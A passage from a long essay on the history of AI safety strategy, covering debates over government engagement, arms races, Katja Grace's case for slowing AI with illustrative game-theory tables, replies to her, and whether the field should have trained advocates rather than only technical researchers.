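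Others held the same belief more casually. Around 2013 Brian Tomasik, a writer on altruism and long-term risks, posted an essay on LessWrong called *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. One commenter replied that most governments were "still in the process of noticing the internet" and probably employed nobody to notice the danger from AI. The commenter added that if governments seemed to be overlooking AI, "we should probably encourage it".

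That last remark makes sense only if informed governments are worse than ignorant ones, which was roughly what Tomasik feared. He thought there was a decent chance that governments would build the first AGI. Unless the militaries of powerful countries were very naive, they would not let private research continue indefinitely, and at some point the US military would confiscate the project from a company such as Google. International hostility would then make countries more inclined to use AI as a weapon and to skimp on safety to improve their chances of winning, and less willing to give people in rival countries a say in the system's goals.

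A friend of Tomasik's added that if the idea of an AI arms race became widely known, governments might take it seriously and start the race earlier, leaving less time for work on Friendly AI. Tomasik quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the United States would not try to prevent advanced AI from being created, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to create it first.

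In the comments, the economist James Miller quoted passages from his book *Singularity Rising* in which an imaginary American president decides what to do about a Chinese AI project. In one scenario, the president considers letting each country monitor the other. He gives up the idea because the Chinese project has only twenty software engineers, and with a project small enough to hide, either side could show inspectors a fake one while continuing the real one in secret. He orders his own team to hurry instead.

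Tomasik still recommended international cooperation to donors who did not want to fund MIRI, and he listed ways to prevent a race, such as better verification, stronger treaties and research on how past arms races began. But he suspected that MIRI's kind of research had higher expected value. He was also unsure about secrecy. He consulted people privately before posting, and told readers it was "not completely obvious" that informing governments would do harm on balance. One commenter thought a race between two governments might be better than competition among many private groups, since two countries can negotiate a treaty.

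If governments will not understand AI, talking to them is a waste of time, and if they will race to build it, talking to them is dangerous. Both can be true of the same government only if it understands how powerful AI could be but not how hard it would be to control. That possibility is a reason to be careful about what one tells officials, but a poor reason to tell them nothing. Companies and generals have their own reasons to tell governments about the power of AI, and few people outside the field would have told them about the danger.

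### Rules that bind only the careful

Another commenter on Tomasik's essay was uneasy about discussing AI research at all. The commenter wrote that advising responsible people not to build an AI would increase the risk that "the first AI will be made by someone irresponsible". A decade later this had become one of the main arguments against trying to slow AI down, and the blogger Scott Alexander set it out in detail in 2022.

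Alexander found it odd that people who feared AI had helped to found or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that safety researchers belonged to the same social circle as the people advancing AI. He compared this to a world in which oil executives and environmentalists all went to the same parties. Readers often asked him why the safety side did not campaign against the companies, as environmentalists do. He answered that public shaming would hurt the companies most susceptible to it, which were the same three. If they slowed down, he argued, companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would take the lead.

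Alexander used invented dates to illustrate the choice, asking whether people would prefer that OpenAI build superhuman AI in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048. OpenAI would probably at least try whatever safety methods existed by then. He recognised that the dates matter, because a thirty-year delay might allow so much progress in alignment that even sceptics would use the resulting methods.

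The safety community also had reason to protect its relationship with the AI companies, which paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, and Alexander feared that a campaign against their field would make them hostile.

Alexander did consider regulation. He suggested that safety advocates might form a coalition with trade unions, privacy campaigners and conservatives who distrusted technology. They might also accept rules that suited the largest companies, provided those companies then had to proceed slowly. He thought the biggest obstacle was China, because American rules would not apply there and an agreement sounded very hard to reach. But when he raised this with people in AI policy, they asked whether an agreement was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

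His argument is much stronger against public shaming than against legislation. Public criticism and voluntary pledges mainly affect the companies that care, but a national law applies to Facebook as much as to OpenAI. Foreign developers would still escape the law unless controls on scarce equipment could reach them. People who cited the argument as a reason to avoid politics in general were therefore applying it to methods it fits less well.

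### Politics as a danger to clear thinking

The best-known source for the worry that politics would distort the community's own thinking is Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*. He argued that people evolved in groups where being on the wrong side of a political argument could get them killed, so they now treat arguments as soldiers, supporting every argument for their own side and attacking every argument for the other. Even otherwise level-headed scientists can do this once an issue has two political camps.

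The essay's advice was narrower than its title suggests. Yudkowsky advised people who wanted to teach rationality to avoid examples from current politics. He cited a standard AI problem about whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist, and thought this example would needlessly annoy Republican students. He called politics "a terrible domain in which to learn rationality", but also an important one where people should use it. He added that he was not asking anyone to be apolitical, and the essay does not discuss AI policy.

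The title nevertheless became a slogan on LessWrong. One member found it strange that a community could discuss ethics and taking over the world without expecting to raise a political controversy, since a Friendly AI would reduce the power of every active politician, and its designers would have to weigh different people's values, much as the designers of a voting system do. Years later, a supporter of AI regulation guessed that the old norm was one reason LessWrong had paid so little attention to governance, but this is hard to test. Yudkowsky's essay is good evidence that the community avoided party politics in its discussions, but only weak evidence that anyone stayed away from officials for that reason.

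### Grace's case for slowing down AI

Katja Grace (2022) challenged most of these beliefs in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace leads AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, and published the essay on 22 December, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release. She used "slowing down" to mean reducing the general pace of AI progress, moving effort from dangerous kinds of AI to safer ones, or halting some kinds until developers could be confident they were safe.

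Grace used an imaginary conversation to describe how people around her had treated the idea. Some people propose to save the world by designing a godlike AI of perfect goodness, work on it for a decade and a half, and give up because it is too hard. When others suggest trying to stop the dangerous AI instead, they reply that this would mean coordinating many people, and that they are not delusional. The scene is a caricature, but Yudkowsky had called local strategies the most plausible and a complete halt close to impossible. Grace's main complaint was that people applied a double standard, meeting enormous technical difficulties with enthusiasm but letting political difficulties end the discussion.

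She cautioned that she had only "a one-person window" into a large community, and that people in Washington might have had quite different conversations. She knew that some researchers were already considering related ideas under other names, and that many people tried not to speed AI up. But she saw no serious thought about actively slowing AI down now. She had no strong view on whether any particular attempt would be a good idea.

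Grace collected many reasons people gave for dismissing the idea of slowing AI, including Alexander's. The less respectable ones included hoping that advanced AI would arrive in time to extend one's own life, not wanting to look like a Luddite, and being too interested in the intellectual problem of building minds. People also tended to imagine that slowing AI meant terrorism or a perfect global treaty, when it could mean something as ordinary as persuading companies to agree on when to pause a product's release. She suspected that people treated every force as either zero or infinite, and so counted any delay that could not last forever as no delay at all.

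Grace answered most of the serious reasons. Yudkowsky had written earlier in 2022 that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace replied that even a year could be valuable, because research would continue and politics and public opinion can change quickly. Some thought the public could never follow the argument, but she said she had rarely had trouble explaining it to strangers, including taxi drivers and a make-up artist. The median machine-learning researcher in surveys already put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%. She guessed, while admitting she had little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would be enough for a decent slowdown.

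The conversations with strangers are weak evidence, since people often agree politely with a passenger or a customer. But one reader of the essay found that friends and family thought the idea was crazy. Agreement also doesn't show that people would vote on the issue or make sacrifices for it.

Some people feared that ignorant officials would write the wrong rules. Grace thought this mattered less than it seemed, because obstructing an activity takes much less understanding than making it go well, and badly designed regulations slow things down every day. A commenter suggested, without much confidence, that a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million might bring powerful AI sooner by pushing researchers away from scale and towards better algorithms. Even so, the objection is a real problem for Grace's answer, because a rule that slows one route to AI may speed up another.

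Grace also rejected the idea that campaigning for caution would betray friends in the industry. AI researchers do not want to destroy the world, she argued, and have no right to endanger it. People who feared retaliation from companies should say so rather than call their own side disloyal. In any case, only the safety community could betray that friendship, and many people outside it could campaign instead. She also thought strategists too often spoke as if they could act only on behalf of the United States. She had recently written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, and roughly a hundred had replied, much as American researchers would.

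### Technologies that people held back

Grace listed technologies that seem valuable but, because of concerns about safety or ethics, have advanced much more slowly than they could have, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, fracking, geoengineering and human cloning. The list was a response to the common assumption that a valuable technology is bound to arrive whatever anyone does. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. In the 1970s biologists organised a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA and then agreed on guidelines for the rest. Countries have also largely avoided genetically modifying humans without any explicit agreement to do so, even though it might make them more competitive.

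She thought economic pressure was weaker than people assume, even when nobody tries to resist it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930, bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans.

These examples show that people can slow a valuable technology, but it is less clear that AI resembles them. One commenter noted that countries held back nuclear power while continuing to build nuclear weapons. Militaries might likewise go on developing the most dangerous AI while the public lost the benefits. Another commenter said that new technologies are easier to restrict than established ones. Governments could restrict genetically modified crops at little immediate cost, whereas fossil fuels were already used throughout the economy. On that view, restraint would have been easiest before AI became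 profitable, which is an argument for having started early.

Readers also argued about research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The risk is easy to understand and the research has few powerful defenders, yet governments were still paying for it after the Covid pandemic. Steven Byrnes thought anyone who expected governments to act sensibly on AI should be able to explain this failure. Someone replied that the United States had already restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, a far more costly step than any it had taken on the virus research. The chip restrictions do show that governments can act decisively on AI, but they were meant to keep America ahead, so they also fit the belief that governments will race.

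Grace's other examples involved coordination without any agreement. Almost nobody eats sand, for instance, because almost nobody wants to. She argued that people would avoid building a certain AI in the same way if they understood that it would probably kill them, and that good information might be all the coordination they needed. A commenter objected that companies only ever decide whether to build a system slightly better than the last one. Doing so is nearly always profitable, and it is harmless until AI reaches some dangerous level that nobody can locate. A halt would have to come before that level, while the next step still looked attractive.

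### When racing is the better choice

Grace used simple games to test the claim that each country or company has to race because the others will. In her two-player arms race, building uses up one of a player's units, and a player who builds while the other does not takes ten units from the other. Each player therefore does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built than if both did.

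She then supposed that building might destroy the world. In what she called the suicide race, if anyone builds, both players lose ten units, and each builder loses one more for building. Nobody who understands this game has a reason to build. In a game between the two extremes, building leads to destruction with some probability and otherwise to the ordinary arms race. Grace worked through a 50% chance of destruction. The other rows of the table follow from the same rules, and every figure is one player's average payoff.

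| Chance that building destroys the world | Build alone | Both build | Hold back while the other builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (arms race) | 9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| 30% | 3 | −4 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |
| 95% | −10 | −10.5 | −10 | 0 |
| 100% (suicide race) | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

In the 50% row, a player who builds alone loses one unit by building, then has an even chance of losing or gaining ten, for an average of −1. If the other player holds back, holding back is therefore better, since it gives 0. If the other player builds, holding back gives −10, because the player loses everything either to the disaster or to the winner. Building gives −6, so it is better. Each player's best choice is therefore to do whatever the other does.

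If the probability of destruction is p, a player gets 9 − 20p from building alone and −1 − 10p from building when the other also builds. So a player should always build if p is below 45% and never build if p is above 90%. Between those values, each player should do what the other does.

The middle range is still risky because each player has to guess what the other will do. At 50%, building is the better choice if the other player is more than 20% likely to build. A little suspicion is enough to start a race that neither side wants, so inspections and communication would be very valuable.

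This result depends heavily on how bad extinction is compared with losing the race. Grace's game treats them as equally bad, and she admitted that all the numbers were made up. If each player lost 100 units from extinction instead of ten, then at a 50% risk a player should build only if the other is more than 92% likely to do so. If the other player holds back, building is a mistake if the risk is above about 8%, which is within the range Grace reported for the median machine-learning researcher.

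If the other player is certain to build, building is still the better choice whenever the risk is below 90%, however bad extinction would be, because holding back does not reduce the danger the other player already creates. The argument for racing is therefore strongest against a rival who cannot be persuaded not to build. But the game also assumes that two builders are no more dangerous than one. If a race leaves both sides less time for safety, building becomes less attractive even against such a rival.

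Both players in the game also agree about the risk. A commenter thought Grace had left out how much policy-makers and AI researchers hoped to gain from AI, and how much governments feared one another. If a rival instead puts the risk at only 10%, it may build regardless of what others do, and a player who puts the risk at 50% should then build too. The most optimistic player can therefore lead everyone to build. But this also makes persuasion more valuable, because changing the rival's estimate could change what both players do.

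Grace tried a more complicated model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed, and one player's safety work partly helps the other. In one example, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of leaving the world stuck with something mediocre. The rival puts all its effort into speed and has somewhat worse values. The better choice in the model is to put everything into safety and let the rival win, because half of that safety work carries over to the rival's system, though most people would expect racing to be right. Grace did not think the models were very good, and concluded only that it is far from obvious that anyone should race, which the calculations support.

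Alexander later made another argument against describing AI development as a race. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he pointed out that nobody won a race for electricity, cars or computers in a way that changed the balance of power for long. He argued that AI would be different only if a sudden takeoff gave the first mover an advantage, in which case there would be no time to correct mistakes and alignment would matter most of all. People who dismiss the danger as science fiction therefore have no good reason to insist on winning. He allowed that a lead in AI might decide a badly timed war. A government could care a great deal about that even if it doesn't expect a sudden takeover.

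### The replies to Grace

Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, agreed that there was relatively little work on slowing AI but thought the essay covered too many different things. He would have defined slowing AI as reducing how fast the capabilities of the world's AI systems improve. Many of Grace's suggestions did not fit that definition, and many were already happening. He thought much of her argument addressed doubts about AI policy in general. If he was right, slowing AI was neglected, as she described, but governance as a whole was less so.

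A similar disagreement arose over the field's attitude to outsiders. Andrew Critch, a researcher who left MIRI around 2017, recalled that for years LessWrong users had reacted badly to any suggestion that ordinary people could understand the risk and were worth coordinating with. Another commenter called this accusation unfair, arguing that all of AI governance depends on that idea. Both may have accurately described their own circles.

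The alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave two reasons to be sceptical of slowing down AI development, even if it were feasible. The first was that a pause could create what researchers call an overhang. If developers stop training larger systems while chips and algorithms keep improving, the next system they train could be much more capable than the last, with no intermediate systems to learn from. That would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. The second was that slowing down would mostly penalise safety-conscious developers. Public pressure might lead to limits on companies that openly say they are building AGI, while a company that dismissed the idea of AGI could call its systems powerful tools and carry on. Shah added that his own limited time seemed better spent on good alignment techniques.

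The overhang is a serious objection to a short pause in training alone. It applies less to policies that also slow chip production, which Grace had included among her options. Shah's point about careful companies improves on Alexander's because it explains how even a law could miss the companies that most need regulating. But lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by regulating the amount of computation used, whatever a company calls its product. Grace had briefly considered whether faster progress might be safer and concluded that the arguments could go either way. This was the least developed part of her essay, and Shah's objection was directed at it.

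Another commenter agreed that the public was somewhat worried but thought this would have little effect while scientists and officials were unconvinced. According to this commenter, President Obama had asked his scientific advisers about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and the conclusion was that it described no immediate threat. The commenter thought it would be easier to get companies and governments to pay for research that could demonstrate the danger than to get them to stop AI development. On this view, technical research could help politically by producing evidence of danger convincing enough to make legislation possible.

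A reviewer who returned to the essay a year or more later called it one of the most important LessWrong posts of 2022. The reviewer remembered a large shift in strategy around the time it appeared, after which slowing AI became a much more common goal, and guessed that the essay had been very influential. This is hard to confirm because ChatGPT had just shown millions of people what AI could do, and many in the field might have changed their minds without Grace's essay.

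The same reviewer had hesitated over an early draft and, despite largely accepting Grace's case, still had reservations. The reviewer held that technological progress has been the main source of humanity's success, so there should be a very strong presumption against stopping any of it. But the arguments that won public support for slowing AI were often about lost jobs, copyright or disinformation, and similar arguments would justify stopping a great many harmless technologies. Campaigners who made alliances on such grounds might gradually come to believe things they had at first only found useful. This old worry about politics and clear thinking applies to how people campaign, and a campaign that argued openly from the danger of extinction would avoid much of it.

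### Ngo on bad outcomes that look inevitable

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and on governance at OpenAI, later suggested a reason people in the field find such pessimism persuasive. He was responding to a blog post in which Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the American government for undermining its own lead over China in AI. Mowshowitz wrote that if the government's priority was to win the race, it should at least try to win. Ngo thought this illustrated a common mistake, which he called "jumping down the slippery slope".

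Ngo suggested that people who think about a situation very abstractly often conclude that it must end in a bad equilibrium, meaning an outcome that no participant can improve by acting alone. They are then almost offended when somebody doesn't behave as they predicted. Ngo recognised the feeling in himself. He is sometimes tempted to tell a shopkeeper who kindly charges less than the market price that they don't understand economics, although he is glad of the kindness. In AI safety this habit can do real harm. It is strange to explain to a government how to race better when it is neglecting a race that one hopes will never happen.

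One defender of Mowshowitz pointed out that Mowshowitz did not want anyone to build superhuman AI soon. He was showing people who wanted to win the AI race that even their own goal required stricter controls on chips. Such an argument doesn't necessarily endorse the race, but it may still encourage it.

Ngo's diagnosis fits some of the earlier reasoning well. Tomasik's friend expected governments to race as soon as they understood AI, and Miller's president gave up on monitoring before trying it. Both based a prediction on a simple model of incentives and paid little attention to the many cases in which countries have not acted as such a model implies.

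But explaining why people are drawn to a conclusion does not refute it. In Grace's game, two players who put the risk at 30% will both build unless something outside the game changes their incentives, even if both see clearly that this leaves them worse off. A country that holds back may lose a great deal to a single rival that does not, unlike a shopkeeper, who can charge low prices for years without being ruined by one greedy competitor. Whether governments would behave like the players in the game depends on what they believe about the danger and whether they can check on one another, and few people in the field had tried to find out before 2022.

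## The case that technical work suited the people available

One explanation for why so few people had looked into how governments would behave is that the field had a few hundred members at most, many of them mathematicians, computer scientists or philosophers. Even if governance and public engagement were valuable in general, these people may have been better suited to technical work.

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher who has worked as a contractor for MIRI, made this case in the comments on *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023). About seven months after ChatGPT's release, a LessWrong member had asked there why the field had prepared so little for persuading the wider world. Kwa asked in reply what specific people should have done instead, and doubted that any of them could have done better. Rohin Shah had finished his doctorate, started a newsletter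 on alignment research in 2018 and joined DeepMind in 2020. Rob Miles had run a YouTube channel on AI safety since 2017, and Kelsey Piper had written for the news site Vox since 2018. Jason Matheny had co-chaired the task force behind the US government's 2016 AI strategic plan, and then founded CSET.

The alternative to technical research, as Kwa saw it, was to have some technical researchers, "mostly computer science nerds with no particular talent at talking to people", plan a media campaign. Nobody knew in advance which policies to ask for or which objections to answer, so the plan would have become outdated every couple of years. For fifteen years the public had cared far more about the economy and health care than about AI, and Kwa saw no sign that this would change as suddenly as it did with ChatGPT.

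Kwa's examples only partly support his argument. They show that people with a gift for policy or communication did use it, but also that such work was possible well before ChatGPT, since an official worked on a national AI plan in 2016 and a journalist wrote about the risk for a large audience in 2018. Kwa also chose well-known successes, and there were some less visible ones. Another commenter, who had spent about a year and a half in Washington, knew ten to twenty people there who worked mainly on AI policy and had met perhaps a hundred more. Most had started before 2022, and few spent much time on LessWrong.

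Shah replied that for at least a couple of years he had expected alignment to become a mainstream subject and the quality of the discussion to then fall. He didn't see how he could improve it much, because he thought he was a less gifted persuasive writer than Yudkowsky and that his views would spread less easily. He planned instead to talk in detail with individuals and small groups, and especially to advise people who make important decisions. This was a major reason he went to work at an AI company. He thought the plan had gone fairly well but warned that there would be little public evidence of it. His account suggests that some people in technical jobs were also trying to influence decisions, which wouldn't show up in a count of job titles.

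FHI was just as short of people. A researcher who had been there recalled a discussion in about 2019 of the growing hostility between people who worked on AI safety and people who worked on AI ethics, meaning present harms such as discrimination. The researcher expected the split to get worse once worries about AI became mainstream, and proposed that each side attend the other's conferences and write papers in the other's terms, but nobody had time. The researcher wrote that FHI had dozens of topics that each deserved a whole organisation but got about a fifth of one junior person's time. Toby Ord, a senior colleague, was writing *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, and the researcher still thought that was a better use of his time.

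These are all recollections from 2023, when people had a reason to defend what they had done. But MIRI had used a similar argument in 2013 to justify leaving most outreach to others.

### What a researcher gives up by switching

Economists call this reasoning comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in advocacy if they give up less research for each unit of advocacy than other people would. They may still be worse at advocacy than someone who should stick to research.

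Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher can produce either one unit of research or a quarter of a unit of advocacy in a year. Switching to advocacy is worthwhile only if a unit of advocacy is worth more than four units of research. Suppose a colleague can produce either a tenth of a unit of research or a fifth of a unit of advocacy. The researcher is better at both jobs, but the colleague gives up only half a unit of research for each unit of advocacy. If a unit of advocacy is worth two units of research, the colleague should do advocacy and the researcher should keep doing research.

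The value of advocacy also changes with the public's interest. When hardly anyone is listening, a unit of advocacy might be worth only a fifth of a unit of research, and even a talented advocate might do more good in other work. If something like ChatGPT raises that value to five units of research, some researchers should switch to advocacy. Kwa's defence therefore fits a field that stayed technical until about 2022 and then moved quickly towards advocacy.

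Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, moved away from technical work slightly before most others. He said in the thread that he had expected Google to see AI as a threat to its search engine once AI systems did well enough on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Before ChatGPT's release he had also been at a rich person's party where well-connected guests were becoming anxious about AI. During 2022 he did much less technical work and wrote about AI risk for experts and the public. His organisation also held a competition for short arguments about the risk. He concluded from it that he could not rely on the community for such writing, and one of the organisers said nearly all the entries were "not very good". This is some evidence that a figure as low as a quarter-unit is realistic for many people in the field.

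A researcher's output may also be lower than one unit. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good), argues that researchers outside the leading companies cannot study the newest models, and that a company may decline to use a safeguard that would slow it down. If these problems halve the value of an outsider's research, advocacy has to be worth only twice as much as research at its original value to justify a switch. The post also recommends tasks such as writing letters and putting up posters, which a mathematician may do nearly as well as anyone else.

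### Hiring someone else

An organisation can hire people who already know how to do advocacy, so it doesn't have to turn its researchers into advocates. The table extends the illustrative example. Each threshold is the research given up divided by the advocacy gained.

| Illustrative choice | Research given up | Advocacy gained | Pays if a unit of advocacy is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher switches for a year | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
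| The same salary pays for an experienced advocate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The advocate costs half as much again, and a researcher spends a quarter of the year teaching them | 1.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
| As in the row above, but the advocate is half as effective on an unfamiliar subject | 1.75 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| There are no more suitable researchers to hire, and one spends a quarter of the year teaching the advocate | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

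If a unit of advocacy is worth two units of research, no researcher in this example should switch, but an organisation that can find a capable advocate should hire one. A researcher can therefore be right to stay in research even when their employer is wrong to hire only researchers.

The defence is stronger if advocates are hard to find or slow to learn the subject, as in the fourth row. Hendrycks complained that the only way to become an expert on existential risk from AI was to live in Berkeley. Another commenter thought he was exaggerating, but *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, described a similar problem. Many of the field's ideas existed only in people's heads and in "lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces", so an experienced lobbyist could not have learned them by reading. The same problem had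 helped to discourage MIRI from doing strategy research in 2013.

Advocates can also do harm by making the case badly. Suppose one in four hires does as much damage as each of the others does good. The average hire then produces half a unit of advocacy, which doubles the threshold in the second row to two. Farquhar found that organisations had this worry at the time. But the risk is a reason to choose advocates carefully, and an organisation might reasonably expect experienced people to make fewer mistakes than its own researchers.

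The last row matters most for a field with plenty of money. Once an organisation has hired every researcher it considers good enough, spending more on advocates takes little away from research. MIRI was hardly in that position in 2011, though the largest donors may have been a decade later.

### Waiting for something to ask for

Advocates also need something to ask for, and in the 2010s the field had not agreed on which laws or treaties it wanted. One commenter in the 2023 thread argued that nobody can communicate a plan that does not exist, and that acting without a good plan can make matters worse. The commenter gave OpenAI as an example of a project that had sped AI up.

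Which policies to demand also depended on technical questions that nobody had settled. A commenter on the effective altruists' forum post argued that if alignment is very hard, governments mainly need ways to delay AI until researchers have solved it; if alignment is easy, it is more important to stop criminals from misusing AI and to keep it from making a catastrophic war more likely. An advocate who had committed the field to either programme in 2012 might have had to reverse it later, losing some credibility.

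This is a good reason not to campaign for a detailed bill too early, but a weaker reason not to prepare at all. People learn which policies would work partly by doing governance research, so a field that waits for clear demands before hiring anyone to work on policy could wait a very long time. Some measures would also be useful under several assumptions. The LessWrong member who had asked the question replied that MIRI could have set up a policy group in Washington, ready to press for rules on large training runs or chip production. Such rules would not have solved alignment, but they might have given researchers more time.

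Suppose, again for illustration, that a policy plan takes one person a year to write and goes out of date after two years. Keeping one current for a decade would take five person-years. If the chance of a political opening is 5% each year, there is about a 40% chance of at least one during the decade. A field of ten people would spend a twentieth of its time on a plan that probably would not be needed. In a field of 400, which was 80,000 Hours' estimate for the start of 2023, the same work would take about 0.125% of the field's time. A field that size could have kept several plans current, each for different assumptions about alignment, with little effect on its other work.

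Shah partly accepted this criticism. He had assumed that the field would ask for stronger measures gradually, as more people became convinced. The speed of the change in 2023 surprised him, and if he had expected it, he would have wanted the community to have more "huge asks" ready. He made this judgement in hindsight, but his original assumption was a political forecast, and the field had few people whose job was to question it.

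### Skills that the field chose

Kwa treats the community's lack of talent for communication as a given, but over twenty years a community also chooses whom to recruit and what to teach them. The member who had asked the question suggested that twenty years was long enough to train a generation of people for policy positions, and that this would probably have been much easier than training alignment researchers. The member's example was the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers in the United States that began modestly and became very influential.

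The society is an encouraging example but not a typical one, because it could recruit from law schools full of ambitious students and a major political party was receptive to its ideas. Still, people can learn to do advocacy. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example produces a quarter-unit of advocacy in the first year, half a unit in the second, three-quarters in the third, and a full unit each year after that. Over ten years, the researcher would produce 8.5 units of advocacy instead of ten units of research, so switching is worthwhile if a unit of advocacy is worth at least about 1.2 units of research. Over three years, it would have to be worth two. Someone who expected superhuman AI within a few years therefore had more reason to rely on their existing skills, but most of the early field had enough time to learn new ones.

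The Singularity Institute's 2011 plans show that the field mostly looked for technical people. Even at FHI, the researcher who had no time to deal with the split with AI ethics was busy with technical research and a summer school on AI alignment, among other projects. Some of the time the field could not spare for outreach went into training more researchers.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how the community grows and produces knowledge. They analysed web forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research on AI safety, and prize competitions, and concluded that community-building and research reinforced each other. They illustrated this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums, and takes a job building large language models at a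 technology company. In the evenings the student reads papers from those forums on how to make the models safer.

A community that recruits in this way will tend to get more of the skills it already has. However, Ahmed and colleagues described the community's culture and did not compare the prospects of programmers and campaigners within it. They also listed policy advocacy among the methods the community had developed for spreading its ideas, so it was no longer purely technical by the time of their study.

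Transformer's late 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* draws on interviews with researchers in universities, companies and non-profits. Alex Altair, who had recently been choosing people for a new research team, told the reporter that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, even professional alignment researchers have to earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. Transformer also reported that a tight circle of donors with ties to effective altruism pays for much of the training of new researchers. The largest is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder.

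Money and status can change which skills people acquire. Transformer gave the example of mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal parts of neural networks to work out how they produce their results. So many students wanted to work on it that some university researchers in a neighbouring field took it up to supervise them. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained the attraction in a 2024 paper: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." If grants and other incentives can draw people into a technical specialism, they could presumably have drawn some into policy or communication.

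Most of Transformer's evidence comes from after 2022, so it can't show how a small non-profit hired people in 2010. Much of it is also about the field's distance from academic computer science rather than from the public. One reader who commented on the report did address the public, and thought that researchers who mostly talk to one another never learn to explain their work to anyone else, so they publish raw technical papers, tell few human stories and appeal to abstract calculations about billions of future lives. If so, Kwa was right that many researchers were poor advocates, but this was partly because they had so little practice in the field.

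Some members of the community went further and discouraged outreach. A volunteer who helped build a public website on AI safety wrote in the 2023 thread that the subculture had many more thinkers than doers, and that the thinkers had little faith in the public and sometimes told the doers not to try. An organiser of the 2022 writing competition recalled that the competition was very controversial on LessWrong because it looked too much like advocacy. The organiser thought norms against advocacy were fair for a place devoted to research, but said they had a "chilling effect" on would-be advocates. Someone with a talent for persuasion might reasonably have looked for another cause.

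### Individuals, organisations and funders

Critics of the field's priorities often accept that technical work suits the individuals doing it. The member who started the 2023 thread agreed that it made no sense to take qualified researchers away from their work. The effective altruists' forum post also accepts that its readers' advantage lies in technical work, but argues that the community as a whole gives too little priority to governance and advocacy. Both views can be true, since people can each choose the job that suits them best and still leave important work undone as a group.

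The defence is less convincing for students than for established researchers. A twenty-year-old who became worried about AI in 2012 had not yet specialised, and could have studied law or public policy with little extra effort. Such students often took advice about what the field needed, so the people who gave it share responsibility for the skills the field later lacked.

Whether an organisation should specialise in technical work depends mainly on its size. MIRI had a small budget and an unusual group of mathematicians, so it could reasonably specialise. But a division of labour only works if somebody makes sure the other jobs get done, and nobody was in charge of the whole field.

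Large donors were the closest thing the field had to a coordinator. They could see which kinds of work were missing, and they had no technical skills that would go to waste if they funded something else. They did not simply reward technical work. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found that funding for governance outpaced publications on the subject, while interpretability got about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Grants exclude the salaries that companies pay their own researchers, so the $1 million probably understates interpretability's funding. The governance finding is consistent with Open Philanthropy's large grant to found CSET.

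The donors' record is weaker on public engagement. By Farquhar's count, outreach received under 3% of the field's spending in 2016, although he forecast about 12% for 2017. Donors had helped to start new organisations in technical research and governance, and could have tried the same with public engagement even if they had few good proposals to choose from. At the learning rate in the earlier example, someone who began training as an advocate at the start of 2019 would have been fully productive in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. But nobody in 2019 knew that date, and a donor funding such training would have had to accept that the advocates might spend a decade talking to uninterested people.

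## The case that the public and politics were neglected

Critics of the early field think that training advocates in 2012 would have been money well spent. Donors would have waited about ten years for a large audience, but the advocates would have been ready when ChatGPT attracted one. These critics argue that a campaign that starts only once people are interested starts too late. They also argue that private dealings with companies and officials crowded out public pressure, that people exposed to a risk are owed a say in it, and that ordinary people were readier to listen than the field assumed. These arguments apply to different years and organisations, and someone can accept one without accepting the rest.

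### Starting before anyone is interested

The LessWrong post *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* describes in detail what the field could have prepared between about 2010 and 2020, including media training, explanations of the danger for every level of education, answers to predictable objections, paid policy advocates with contacts in politics, and even slogans and bumper stickers. It argues that the field should have waited to campaign until the subject was culturally relevant, but had everything ready by then.

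Another participant in that discussion had started writing a non-technical book on AI safety in June 2022 and wished they had started earlier. They thought a large donor should have spent up to $1 million, several years before, on five to ten accessible books about AI and other catastrophic risks. The cost would have been a serious objection in 2014, when $1 million was more than half of what Farquhar counted as the whole field's spending, but a minor one in 2020, when it was about 2% of 80,000 Hours' estimate.

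Holly Elmore made the fullest case for public campaigning in a 2023 essay. She had come to AI from animal advocacy, and she founded the US branch of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced systems. She gave several reasons why delay makes a campaign harder as well as later:

- People come to like AI products and depend on them.
- The issue may become partisan.
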